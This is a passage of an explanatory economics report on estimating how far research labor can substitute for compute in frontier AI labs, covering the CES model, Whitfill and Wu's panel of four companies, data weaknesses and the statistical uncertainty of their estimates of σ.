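# Estimating How Far Researchers Can Substitute for Compute in AI Research from Frontier Lab Data

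## What the elasticity measures and why an estimate was wanted

The elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute measures how easily an AI company can make up for a shortage of one by using more of the other when it tries to improve its systems. Compute is computing power, which AI companies get mostly from specialized chips called GPUs. Research labor, or cognitive labor, is the work of thinking up experiments, coding them and interpreting the results, whether people or AI systems do it. Economists have long estimated such elasticities for factories and whole economies. In 2025 two doctoral students in economics, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, used data on four leading AI companies to estimate this one and got two results that support opposite conclusions.

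Interest in the elasticity comes from one scenario. Suppose AI systems learn to do everything an AI researcher does. A company could then run a great many of them at once, so its research labor would jump while its stock of chips stayed about the same, because new chips need factories, power and time. If the extra labor made AI improve much faster, the better software would let the same chips run more artificial researchers, who would improve the software again. This accelerating progress on fixed hardware is called a software intelligence explosion. It would stall if research could not speed up without more chips to run experiments on.

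For *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), the research organization Forethought asked five researchers at leading AI companies about a scenario in which 30 digital copies replace each employee and each copy thinks 30 times as fast, raising cognitive labor 900-fold. The main conclusion from the interviews was that compute for experiments would probably be a bottleneck, since finding better algorithms often requires expensive tests. Five opinions can suggest that a bottleneck exists, but they are a poor guide to whether it would limit progress to two times or a hundred times today's pace. An estimate of the elasticity could help determine that limit.

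### The elasticity and the CES formula

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. If researchers' wages rise 10% relative to the price of compute and σ is 2, a company uses about 20% more compute per researcher, and the share of its budget that goes to people falls. If σ is 0.5, it uses only about 5% more compute per researcher, and the share going to people rises, because the company needs them nearly as much as before and pays more for each. If σ is exactly 1, the shares do not change. Economists call two inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

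So far this is a statement about purchases. What people arguing about an intelligence explosion care about is production, meaning how much research comes out of a given mix of labor and compute. The usual bridge between the two is the CES production function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"), a formula that combines two inputs into one output with the same σ everywhere:

$$Y = \left[\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

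Here *Y* is the pace of AI software progress, *K* is compute, *L* is cognitive labor and α is a weight between 0 and 1. The exponent ρ is related to the elasticity σ by σ = 1/(1 − ρ), so ρ is negative when the inputs are complements and positive when they are substitutes. If a company buys its inputs at market prices and minimizes the cost of the research it gets, its purchases respond to prices with the same elasticity. This is why a researcher might use a company's spending records to estimate σ.

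When ρ is 1, σ is infinite and output is a weighted sum of the two inputs, so either could produce output alone. As ρ approaches 0, σ approaches 1 and the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, *K*^α *L*^(1−α), in which doubling labor always multiplies output by the same factor. As ρ approaches minus infinity, σ approaches 0 and only the scarcer input affects output, so a lab short of compute would gain nothing by hiring more researchers.

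### The ceiling on progress with fixed compute

For any negative ρ there is a greatest speed-up that labor alone can buy. Tom Davidson of Forethought worked through the implications in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Measure today's labor and today's compute as 1 each, so that today's pace is also 1. Now hold compute fixed and let labor grow without limit. Since ρ is negative, *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero, and all that remains of the formula is

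$$Y_{\max} = \alpha^{1/\rho}$$

With equal weights (α = 0.5), the ceiling on the speedup is 2 raised to the power 1/|ρ|. For ρ = −0.4 the ceiling is 2^2.5, or about 5.7, so an unlimited supply of researchers, however brilliant, would speed up progress about 6 times. For ρ = −0.2 the ceiling is 2^5, or 32, and at ρ = 0 there is none.

The table sets these ceilings beside what the same formula gives for the 900-fold increase in labor from the interviews.

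| ρ | σ | Ceiling with unlimited labor | Speed-up with 900 times the labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 | 2.0 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 | 3.7 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 | 4.8 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 10 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 | 17 |
| 0 | 1 | none | 30 |

The ceiling is extremely sensitive to σ just below 1. Raising σ from 0.71 to 0.91 lifts the ceiling from 6 to over 1,000, and few economists would claim to know an elasticity that precisely. The pace in the last column varies much less than the ceiling. A lab with 900 times the labor gets 10 times the pace at ρ = −0.2 and 17 times at ρ = −0.1. Much of the disagreement over small negative values of ρ is therefore about the later stages of an explosion, when labor has grown by many more orders of magnitude.

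The weight α also matters, though Davidson treats it as secondary and sets it to one half throughout. At ρ = −0.4, raising the weight on compute to two thirds cuts the ceiling from about 6 times to under 3, and lowering it to one third raises the ceiling to almost 16. The ceiling of 6 times therefore depends on a guess about how much of research is compute.

### Epoch AI's objection and the borrowed 0.7

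Davidson was replying to Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI and studies its future. Researchers there had earlier tried to measure how quickly software ideas get harder to find, as described in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* They concluded that if researcher effort were the only input, a self-sustaining software explosion was about as likely as not. In early 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett challenged the premise that researcher effort is the only input. Their Epoch AI essay, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, mostly argues that automating ordinary jobs will be worth more than automating research, but one section makes an argument about AI research itself, based on complementarity.

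Erdil and Barnett argued that research needs data from experiments as well as thought, and that experiments need compute. If labor and compute are complements, a burst of software-driven progress can last only until compute becomes the constraint, after which further progress requires more GPUs. They noted that, among the software fields they had looked at, AI had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. They conceded that this shows only that compute matters, and leaves open whether extra labor could substitute for it. They also observed that software libraries and, more recently, AI coding tools had already automated much research work without any dramatic acceleration. They acknowledged that this evidence is weaker still, because it concerns how research tasks fit together and does not directly address whether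 labor can substitute for experiments.

Erdil and Barnett needed a value of σ for AI research but wrote that they knew of no good estimate, so they used one from manufacturing. Oberfield and Raval (2014), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, had estimated the elasticity between capital and labor in US manufacturing at about 0.7, stable since 1970. With a value like that, according to Erdil and Barnett, a software explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

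It is not obvious how Epoch got from a σ of 0.7 to "less than tenfold" improvement. Davidson could not tell either, and reconstructed the argument from the ceiling on the speed of progress. A σ of 0.7 gives a ρ of about −0.4, which implies a top speed 6 times today's. (Without rounding, ρ is −0.43 and the ceiling is 5.) But a ceiling on speed does not by itself limit total improvement. If software efficiency now triples every year, a lab working at 6 times that pace would reach a tenfold gain in about four months. For the explosion to end before a tenfold gain, ideas must also get harder to find quickly enough to slow progress once additional labor has stopped helping. Epoch's conclusion may well still hold, but it depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find as well as on σ.

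Oberfield and Raval estimated the borrowed figure from data on individual manufacturing plants. In their framework, the elasticity for the whole sector has two sources. When wages rise, a single plant can change its mix of machines and workers, and business can also move between plants that rely more on machines and plants that rely more on people. The weight on each source depends on how widely plants differ in their reliance on capital. The work is careful, but it concerns manufacturing, which is quite different from AI research. The article that Oberfield and Raval (2021) published under the same title also gives a lower range, 0.5 to 0.7, with a slight decline since 1970. Erdil and Barnett cited the working paper, so the value they used is the top of the later range. Taken at face value, the published range would strengthen their case, with ceilings between 2 and 5.

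Davidson lists reasons to expect a higher σ in AI research than in a factory. He also reports secondhand that economists' estimates of ρ in general run from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about 2 and about 100. Erdil and Barnett hedged too, calling their evidence low in quality and allowing that AI research might be an unusual field with σ at 1 or above, though they thought a software explosion should be considered unlikely by default. Both sides relied on the same borrowed numbers and disagreed about how far to trust them.

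### An earlier estimate from computer vision

One attempt to measure σ inside AI research already existed. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), Tamay Besiroglu, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Neil Thompson asked whether deep learning makes research more dependent on capital, and they estimated the elasticity as a check on their method. They gathered 151 computer vision models published between 2012 and 2021. Each model did one of two standard tasks, classifying images in the ImageNet collection or detecting objects in the MS COCO collection.

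For each model, they needed the compute, the quality of the people and the size of the advance. They estimated compute from details in the papers. To measure the quality of the people, they trained a neural network on 49,251 machine learning publications to predict a paper's citations and the prestige of its journal or conference from its authors' track records. The network compressed all the information about the authors into a single number before making its predictions, and they used that number as the team's "human capital". They measured the advance as the model's improvement in accuracy and error rate over the models that researchers at the time treated as the baseline.

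Their main model was Cobb-Douglas, which assumes a σ of 1. In the pooled data, a 1% increase in compute was associated with 0.15% to 0.18% faster progress, and a 1% increase in human capital with 0.28% to 0.30% faster progress. From results like these, they calculated that a cost-minimizing lab should spend 29% to 44% of its research budget on compute, while most US science and engineering fields spend under 20% on capital.

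To see whether the assumption of σ = 1 was reasonable, they replaced Cobb-Douglas with the general CES formula and approximated it as

$$\log g \approx (\theta-1)\log A + \gamma \log S + \beta \log C + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho\gamma\beta\,(\log S - \log C)^2$$

where *g* is the rate of progress, *A* the existing state of the technology, *S* the scientists' human capital and *C* compute. The coefficients γ and β measure how strongly progress responds to scientists and to compute, and θ captures how existing technology affects the search for more. Only the last term contains ρ, and it vanishes when σ is 1. The check therefore comes down to whether a lopsided mix of people and compute, in either direction, goes with more or less progress than the simpler model predicts. Besiroglu and his coauthors re-estimated the equation on 10,000 random resamples of the data. The values of σ clustered very tightly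 around 1, and slightly above 1 for the tasks with the most data.

This estimate seems much more favorable to a software explosion than 0.7, because at σ = 1 the ceiling disappears, but it has three limitations. The approximation is an expansion around σ = 1, so it becomes less accurate the further the true value is from 1. The compute data cover only what the published models used. They leave out failed runs and discarded ideas, which make up a large part of a lab's research compute (computing power spent on experiments, as opposed to final training runs or serving users). The comparison is between papers from the same period. It can show whether a stronger team needs less compute on an image benchmark, but that is far from showing what happens when a company building frontier language models multiplies its workforce by 900 and buys no new chips.

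### Whitfill and Wu's estimate

Parker Whitfill is a PhD student in economics at MIT who has studied whether a shortage of compute for experiments would hold back an intelligence explosion. Cheryl Wu is a PhD candidate in economics at Yale and, according to her GovAI page, a research scholar at that AI governance organization. They took up the problem where Davidson had left it. The main empirical estimate in the discussion came from manufacturing plants, and they thought it unclear how far this could be extrapolated to AI research, so they set out to estimate σ from the choices of AI companies. They first published the results as a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Davidson and others questioned them in the comments. They released a preprint in July 2025 and revised it in August.

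Whitfill and Wu's work is not an Epoch AI publication, though it can be mistaken for one because it turns up in arguments alongside Epoch's. They were answering an objection that Epoch researchers had raised, and they used Epoch's figures for the compute that went into notable AI models and for GPU rental prices. Both later co-wrote pieces for Epoch's newsletter, *Gradient Updates*. Whitfill wrote *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* with Anson Ho, and Wu wrote *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) with Ho and Jean-Stanislas Denain. According to the newsletter's front page, its pieces give their authors' own views, which Epoch as a whole does not necessarily endorse. The economist Phil Trammell, who commented on the forum post before it went up, has since written reports for Epoch too, according to Epoch's page on him.

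Whitfill and Wu fitted two versions of the CES model to data from the same companies. In the first, labor combines with total research compute, and they estimate σ at 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. In the second, labor combines with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models, and they estimate σ at −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and so makes the two near-perfect complements.

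## How the data on four AI companies were assembled

Both estimates come from one small table in which each row describes one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, needed five numbers for every row: how many people the company employed, what it paid them, how much computing went into its released models, how much went into experiments, and what a unit of computing cost. AI companies publish little of this, so Whitfill and Wu pieced the rest together from commercial databases, salary websites, job advertisements and a single press report about OpenAI. They converted all prices to 2023 dollars.

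Whitfill and Wu's regressions measure how compute per employee changed within each company as wages rose relative to the price of compute. An error by the same factor every year does not affect that comparison, and they rely on this repeatedly. Most of the weak figures in the table are acceptable if some proportion stayed constant for a decade, so it is important to check whether it did.

### Which companies and years the panel covers

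The data form what economists call a panel, a table that follows the same companies over time. The four companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's lab DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek.

| Company | Years stated | Firm-years | Years with wages from company accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 2014–2024 | 11 | 2014–2023 |
| OpenAI | 2016–2024 | 9 | 2016–2018 |
| Anthropic | 2022–2024 | 3 | none |
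| DeepSeek | 2023–2024 | 2 | none |
| Total | | 25 | 13 |

Whitfill and Wu give each company its own constant, known as a firm fixed effect, so that only changes within a company inform the estimate. DeepSeek has two years of data and therefore contributes one change, while Anthropic has three years and contributes two. Nearly all the information comes from DeepMind and OpenAI. DeepMind also became a different organization partway through the data, when Google merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, in 2023.

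The stated years add up to 25 firm-years, but both main regressions have 27 observations. The other two can be partly traced from the sample sizes in the paper's robustness checks. The regression on DeepMind alone has 11 observations, which matches its stated years, so neither extra observation is DeepMind's. Leaving out 2024 removes exactly four observations, one per company, so neither is from 2024. The sample from 2020 onwards has 16 observations, while the stated years give 15, so one extra observation is from before 2020 and the other is from between 2020 and 2023. Based on when the companies were founded, the most likely candidates are OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021.

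If so, both rows cover start-up years, when figures for staff and training are least reliable, and two rows out of 27 are enough to affect the results slightly. Parker Whitfill linked to the main data file on the Effective Altruism Forum before the full replication files were ready, so other researchers can rerun the regressions with and without those two rows.

### Headcount and wages

The headcounts come from PitchBook, a commercial database on private companies, which has roughly one figure per company per year. PitchBook does not separate researchers and engineers from operations and product staff, so a salesperson counts as research labor. Whitfill and Wu note that this causes no bias if the mix of staff stayed constant. A constant mix is unlikely at OpenAI, which began the period as a nonprofit lab and ended it selling a product to a mass market. If researchers fell from 80% of its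 staff to 40%, for example, compute per researcher would have grown by twice the factor shown in the panel.

Counting researchers also treats them all as equally good and leaves out any research work that AI systems did. Whitfill and Wu consider this omission very defensible up to 2023 and borderline for 2024, so they also ran the regressions without 2024.

The wage data are reliable in about half of the rows. DeepMind's accounts for 2014 to 2023, and OpenAI's for its nonprofit years from 2016 to 2018, give total spending on staff, which Whitfill and Wu divided by headcount. For the remaining rows, they collected pay figures from job postings, news reports and salary sites such as Glassdoor and levels.fyi, as well as H1B Grader for the United States and the recruitment platform BOSS Zhipin for China. They looked for the pay of level III research scientists, used salary in place of total compensation,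 and assumed that salary makes up 40% of the total.

Company accounts give an average wage for everyone on the payroll, while salary sites give the pay of one grade of researcher. A company's fixed effect would absorb this difference if each company had a single source throughout, but OpenAI's series changes source after 2018 and DeepMind's after 2023, so any jump at the switch looks like a change in wages. Press reports could reduce this problem in some years. Futurism, citing Fortune, reported that OpenAI spent $89.31 million on staff in 2022, and dividing that by headcount would give an average wage like the one from the accounts.

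Salary's 40% share of total compensation is also uncertain. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) modeled pay at AI companies using levels.fyi and a similar site. They put base salaries at $140,000 to $160,000, equity at $35,000 to $490,000, and total compensation, including taxes and benefits, at $210,000 to $690,000. A salary of $150,000 is about 70% of the lowest total and about 20% of the highest. Whitfill and Wu say that the exact share does not matter if it stayed constant. But if equity became a larger part of pay as these companies grew more valuable, salaries understate how much the cost of a researcher rose. The companies would then seem to have reacted to a smaller change in prices than they really did, and the estimate of σ would be too high.

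### The price of compute

Whitfill and Wu based the price of compute on Epoch's data on GPU rental prices. They matched each company with its cloud provider, such as Microsoft Azure for OpenAI, and with the chips it was probably using that year. For OpenAI, they assumed Nvidia's A100 in 2022 and the newer H100 in 2024. They acknowledge that the exact mix of chips involves guesswork.

A newer chip costs more per hour but does far more arithmetic in that hour, so they adjusted for quality by counting the floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps in AI training) that a dollar buys. An H100 rented for $2 an hour and running at its peak of about 10^15 operations a second gives roughly 1.8 × 10^18 operations per dollar. Real workloads run well below the peak, but this again doesn't affect the estimate as long as the shortfall is steady.

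The underlying price data are fairly thin. The collection Cottier and colleagues describe has 90 rental prices from 2015 to 2023, so it starts a year after the panel and ends a year before it. Large AI companies also seldom pay list prices, since they own their chips or negotiate private deals. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), one-year H100 rentals fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to the low $2s during 2024, and Anthropic probably paid less than that because of multi-year discounts and cheaper chips from Google and Amazon.

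Whitfill and Wu defend rental prices by citing an Epoch comparison in which renting and owning came out fairly similar. The two methods give similar growth rates but different cost levels. Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of the largest models of each period both ways, and the rental figures were about twice as high on average. Training costs grew 2.5-fold a year by the rental method and 2.4-fold by the ownership method. This is mostly reassuring, because the regression depends on growth. The agreement is weaker without Google's own TPU chips, whose production costs Cottier and colleagues had to estimate. When they excluded models trained on TPUs, the growth in ownership costs rose to about 2.9-fold a year, significantly above the figure with TPUs included.

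### Training compute and research compute

Training compute comes from Epoch's database of notable AI models. For each year, Whitfill and Wu added up the training compute of each company's models. When a company released no major model in a year, they used the previous year's figure.

Epoch AI describes the list as non-exhaustive. It aims to cover most models that were state of the art when released, have over 1,000 citations or a million monthly users, or have comparable historical importance. It will usually omit models that a company trained and then shelved. Many of the compute figures are estimates. Where possible, Epoch AI calculates them from the size of the model and its training data, or from the number of chips and the length of the run. If a developer has disclosed neither, Epoch infers compute from benchmark scores, which may overestimate the compute used for a model that scores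 well because of better algorithms.

Companies train models months before releasing them, which adds another error. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. The run cost about $390 million, using the midpoints of Epoch's ranges for chips, days and rental price. OpenAI released the model in February 2025. If Whitfill and Wu assigned models to their year of release, a panel that ends in 2024 omits what was probably OpenAI's largest training run of that year.

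Whitfill and Wu had a single data point for research compute, a report by the technology news site The Information that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training compute in 2024. They therefore set research compute at one third of training compute for every company in every year. They call this their coarsest variable and a significant limitation.

As a result, the panel contains no independent information about experiments. What enters the regression as research compute per employee is the compute behind released models, divided by three and then by headcount. It goes up when a company releases bigger models, whatever happened to its experiments. (The same assumption holds the number of frontier-scale experiments constant by construction, which is a more serious problem for the second regression.)

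The reported ratio of research to training spending is ambiguous. OpenAI's figures were $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but the $1 billion was amortized over "multiple years", spreading the cost of research compute across several years' accounts. Epoch assumes a two-year schedule, which puts actual research spending in 2024 at $2 billion and makes the ratio two to three. On a four-year schedule it would be four to three. How OpenAI distinguishes training from research is not public, so Epoch prefers to combine the two.

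### The missing research compute and the q argument

After Whitfill and Wu posted their results on the forum, a commenter applied their method to OpenAI and found that it gives about 4 × 10^25 operations for training in 2023 and 2024, and so about 1.3 × 10^25 for research. On H100s that rent for $2 an hour and run at a quarter of peak speed, that research would take about 15 million GPU-hours and cost about $30 million. But OpenAI spent at least $1 billion on research compute in 2024 alone, more than 30 times as much. The commenter also pointed out that the $3 billion spent on training would have paid for about 50 models the size of GPT-4, and suspected that much of this "training" was really experimentation.

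Wu replied on Twitter, and Whitfill then wrote out the argument on the forum. Let *K* be the research compute recorded in the panel, and suppose the true amount is *qK*, where *q* is the factor by which the panel falls short. With *L* for labor, *w* for the wage, *r* for the price of compute and α for the weight on compute in the CES formula, a company that minimizes its costs chooses its inputs so that

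$$\ln\frac{qK}{L} = \sigma\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} + \sigma\ln\frac{w}{r}$$

Since ln(*qK*/*L*) equals ln *q* + ln(*K*/*L*), the error can move to the other side:

$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \left[\sigma\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} - \ln q\right] + \sigma\ln\frac{w}{r}$$

Everything in the square brackets is a constant, so *q* changes the intercept of the fitted line but not its slope, which is σ. The estimate of σ is the same whether the panel misses half of research compute or 97% of it, provided that *q* is unrelated to relative prices. Because each company has its own intercept, *q* can differ between companies, as long as it stays constant within each.

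This is correct, and it answers the objection as stated. But the intercept also contains α, so without knowing *q*, researchers cannot use the panel to estimate how much weight compute carries in research, which helps determine the ceiling on progress. They also cannot use it to work out how labs divide their budgets. Whitfill cites a report that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries in 2024. Salaries would make up 96% of the combined total if research compute cost $30 million, but 41% if it cost $1 billion. Whitfill also conceded that the mismatch should make everyone less certain of the estimates, because much is unknown about how companies measure research and training compute.

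### Whether the error stayed constant

Better evidence on research compute appeared after the preprint, in October 2025, when Epoch published the breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending that contains the GPT-4.5 estimate. Epoch put research and development compute at $5 billion and the final training runs of released models at about a tenth of that. This largely answers the commenter's question about the $3 billion, most of which did not go into those final runs.

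The spending figures come from documents that investors saw in September 2024 and include projections for the last quarter of that year, but other evidence is consistent with them. The newsletter Where's Your Ed At obtained audited accounts that show OpenAI's research and development expenses were $7.81 billion in 2024 (*OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*). That category normally includes staff as well as compute, so the total is large enough to include Epoch's $5 billion for compute.

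Wu returned to the subject when two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, went public and had to disclose their compute spending. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how many operations it took to train each company's released models, converted them to dollars, and compared the result with the disclosed totals. The last column of the table shows how much each company spent on other research and development compute for every dollar it spent on final runs. The one-third assumption corresponds to $0.33 in that column.

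| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Other R&D compute per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

The one-third assumption is therefore too low, by a factor of 10 for MiniMax and 28 for OpenAI. MiniMax's higher share on final runs depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, but that is an underestimate because the total still includes whatever the company spent on Hailuo research. Denain and Wu also warn that these are shares of spending, not of operations performed. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, with more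 waiting, debugging and failed jobs, so the gap in actual computation is probably smaller.

None of this refutes the *q* argument, which allows the level to be badly wrong. The similarity between three quite different companies gives the argument very little support. The regression already allows for differences between companies, but it needs a ratio that is stable within OpenAI or within DeepMind from 2014 to 2024. The figures all come from about the same time, and two of the three companies are not in the panel.

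An older estimate by Cottier and colleagues suggests that the ratio of other compute to final-run compute has risen. To estimate the full cost of developing a model, they needed to know how much compute went into experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning. From what was known about GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, the open model BLOOM and Meta's general AI infrastructure, they concluded that total development compute was 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. This implies $0.20 to $3 of other compute for each dollar spent on the final run, or about $1.20 at the middle of the range. If OpenAI's ratio was $9.40 to the dollar by 2024, it was about eight times the middle of the range for the GPT-3 period and at least three times the top.

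The comparison is rough because the early figure is an informed guess about computation at several developers, while the later one is in dollars and covers a single company. Still, the ratio kept moving in the same direction after the panel ended. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, while the final training run for GPT-5 was probably smaller than the one for GPT-4.5.

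A yearly split of compute spending between experiments and final runs at one company would resolve the question, but the public totals do not provide one. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists Anthropic's compute spending as $433 million in 2023, and it reportedly rose to $2.5 billion in 2024. These figures include the cost of serving users and start too late to cover most of the panel.

What a drifting ratio does to the raw-compute estimate follows from the same algebra. Suppose that *q* tends to rise or fall with relative prices, so that ln *q* = *a* + *b* ln(*w*/*r*). Substituting this into the equation gives

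$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \left[\sigma\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} - a\right] + (\sigma - b)\ln\frac{w}{r}$$

The regression now recovers σ − *b* instead of σ. If research compute rose tenfold relative to training compute over the period, while wages rose a hundredfold relative to the price of compute, *b* would be 0.5, because a tenfold rise is half of a hundredfold rise on a logarithmic scale. The estimate would then be 0.5 too low, so an estimate of 2.58 would mean a true σ of 3.08. If research compute had instead fallen tenfold relative to training compute, the true σ would be 2.08.

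Drift of this kind is therefore unlikely to have created the finding that labor and compute are substitutes. For a true σ of 1 to appear as 2.58 over a hundredfold change in relative prices, research compute would need to have fallen about 1,400-fold relative to training compute, and the evidence suggests that it rose. The error could still be large. Cottier and colleagues take the price-performance of AI chips to improve by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or about 3.6-fold over four years. If wages had stayed flat from 2020 to 2024 while the ratio of research to training compute rose eightfold, *b* would be about 1.6 for those years. The ratios in 2020 and 2024 are too uncertain to justify adding 1.6 to the estimate, but errors of this size are possible when the research compute for every company and year comes from a single press report.

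## The estimate with raw compute: labor and compute as substitutes

To estimate σ with total research compute, Whitfill and Wu had to set aside a company's other decisions, such as how large a model to train and how many users to serve. They split the company's problem into two steps, only the second of which is needed to estimate σ. The company first chooses its training runs, its service to users and how much research it wants. It then finds the cheapest mix of people and research compute that produces that much research.

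### From cost minimization to a regression

The company minimizes *wL* + *rK*, its spending on labor and research compute, while reaching its research target. At the cheapest mix, the last dollar spent on people adds exactly as much research as the last dollar spent on compute. Otherwise the company could shift a dollar from one to the other and get more research for the same money. With the CES formula, this condition becomes

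$$\frac{w}{r} = \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{1/\sigma}$$

where α is the weight on compute. Taking logarithms and solving for compute per worker gives

$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \sigma\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} + \sigma\ln\frac{w}{r}$$

This is a straight line with slope σ. The regression finds the best-fitting slope, with a separate intercept for each company.

The fitted slope of 2.58 implies a very strong response to prices. A tenfold rise in the wage relative to the price of compute multiplies compute per worker by 10^2.58, or about 380. Spending on labor relative to compute therefore falls to 10/380, or about 1/38, of its earlier level. A company that had split its research budget evenly between people and compute would then spend less than 3% of it on people. With the value of 0.7 from manufacturing, the same price change would raise compute per worker only fivefold, and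 the share spent on people would rise from a half to two thirds.

Compute became much cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024. In the panel, recorded compute per employee grew much faster than the relative price of compute fell, so the share of research budgets spent on people shrank. That share should have grown if the two inputs were complements, which is why the regression estimate implies that they are substitutes.

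### The estimate and its error bars

From 27 firm-years, Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.583. They give two standard errors, 0.341 and 0.657, which measure different kinds of uncertainty.

The smaller one is a clustered standard error. Ordinary standard errors treat every row as an independent piece of evidence, but if a database overstates DeepMind's headcount one year, it probably does so the next year too. Clustering allows for any such connection between the years of one company, while still assuming that the companies are independent of each other. Leaving out a small-sample correction, the formula is

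$$SE^2 = \frac{\sum_g\left(\sum_t \tilde{x}_{gt}\,\hat{u}_{gt}\right)^2}{\left(\sum_g\sum_t \tilde{x}_{gt}^2\right)^2}$$

Here *g* is the company and *t* the year. The term x̃ is the log relative price minus that company's average, and û is the gap between the data and the fitted line. The formula adds up the products of x̃ and û within each company before squaring, so errors that persist from year to year accumulate instead of averaging out. This step is still needed when each company has its own intercept. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022), a guide for applied researchers, explains that such intercepts fully remove the correlation between a company's errors only if whatever the years share affects all of them equally.

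Whitfill and Wu report standard errors but not confidence intervals. The conventional 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is about 1.9 to 3.3.

That interval is too narrow, because the multiplier 1.96 is right only when there are many clusters, and here there are four. The numerator of the formula is therefore a sum of only four squares. Fitting the line also forces the four company totals to add up to zero, so only three can vary freely. The usual remedy is to use a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose multiplier is 3.18. This larger multiplier widens the interval to about 1.5 to 3.7, which still excludes 1.

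Even this is probably too optimistic. MacKinnon and colleagues note that the theory behind the t-distribution assumes clusters of equal size, and that intervals based on it are often still too narrow when there are few clusters. They consider the method fairly reliable with 20 clusters in favorable cases. Whitfill and Wu have four clusters, ranging in size from two rows for DeepSeek to 11 for DeepMind.

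The larger standard error, 0.657, also accounts for possible errors in the data. In the forum version of their work, Whitfill and Wu explained that they added random noise to each variable to match their subjective uncertainty about it. They re-estimated σ many times, drawing new noise and resampling the companies each time, and called the result a Monte Carlo standard error. With the conventional multiplier, this standard error gives an interval for σ of about 1.3 to 3.9.

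Resampling does not solve the problem of having so few companies. If each resample draws four companies at random with replacement, one in 16 will contain neither DeepMind nor OpenAI, leaving only the few rows from Anthropic and DeepSeek. It therefore seems reasonable to use the larger multiplier here too, which gives an interval from about 0.5 to 4.7. With that interval, the data do not rule out a σ of 1 or somewhat below it, although most of the interval is well above 1.

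The simulated noise is also independent across variables, but some likely errors are correlated. Where wages come from company accounts, for example, a headcount that is 20% too high makes both compute per worker and the wage too low by the same factor. Such errors pull the slope towards 1, which here would make the estimate too low. The effect is probably small compared with the very large growth in compute.

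### Other samples

Whitfill and Wu repeated the regression on several subsets of the data and once with a different price of compute. The intervals below use the conventional multiplier, so they are the narrowest that can be defended.

| Sample | Observations | σ | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All firm-years | 27 | 2.583 | 0.341 | 1.9 to 3.3 |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.486 | 0.672 | 0.2 to 2.8 |
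| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.638 | 0.449 | 1.8 to 3.5 |
| DeepMind alone | 11 | 2.297 | 0.556 | 1.2 to 3.4 |
| Adjusted compute prices | 27 | 0.893 | 0.103 | 0.7 to 1.1 |

The subset from 2020 onwards is the most worrying because it covers the years when these companies were most like they are today, and it gives a σ of about 1.5 with an interval that comfortably includes 1. The drop from 2.58 could be chance, since prices vary less over a shorter period and more of the wage data comes from salary websites, but it could also be real. In the forum discussion, Whitfill accepted that σ might change over time and pointed out that if it fell below 1, an intelligence explosion might begin and then die out.

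The estimate barely changes if we exclude 2024, when AI systems may already have done some of the research. But excluding it leaves DeepSeek with only one year of data, which its own intercept fits perfectly, so the new estimate depends only on the other three companies.

The DeepMind regression uses the best wage data and gives nearly the same answer as the full panel. It is reassuring about the wages taken from salary websites, which make up only one of its 11 rows. It is less reassuring about uncertainty, because clustering by company is impossible with one company. The standard error of 0.556 must therefore be of another kind, and Whitfill and Wu do not say which. (They also tried using local wages to isolate changes in pay that the labs did not cause, and got 2.768.)

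### Shared trends

None of these checks accounts for the fact that almost everything in the panel trends in one direction. The regression has no year effects (a constant for each calendar year, shared by all companies), so it counts any growth in compute per worker that coincided with changes in relative prices as an effect of those prices.

When two series grow steadily, the slope is just the ratio of their growth rates:

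$$\hat{\sigma} \approx \frac{\text{growth rate of } K/L}{\text{growth rate of } w/r}$$

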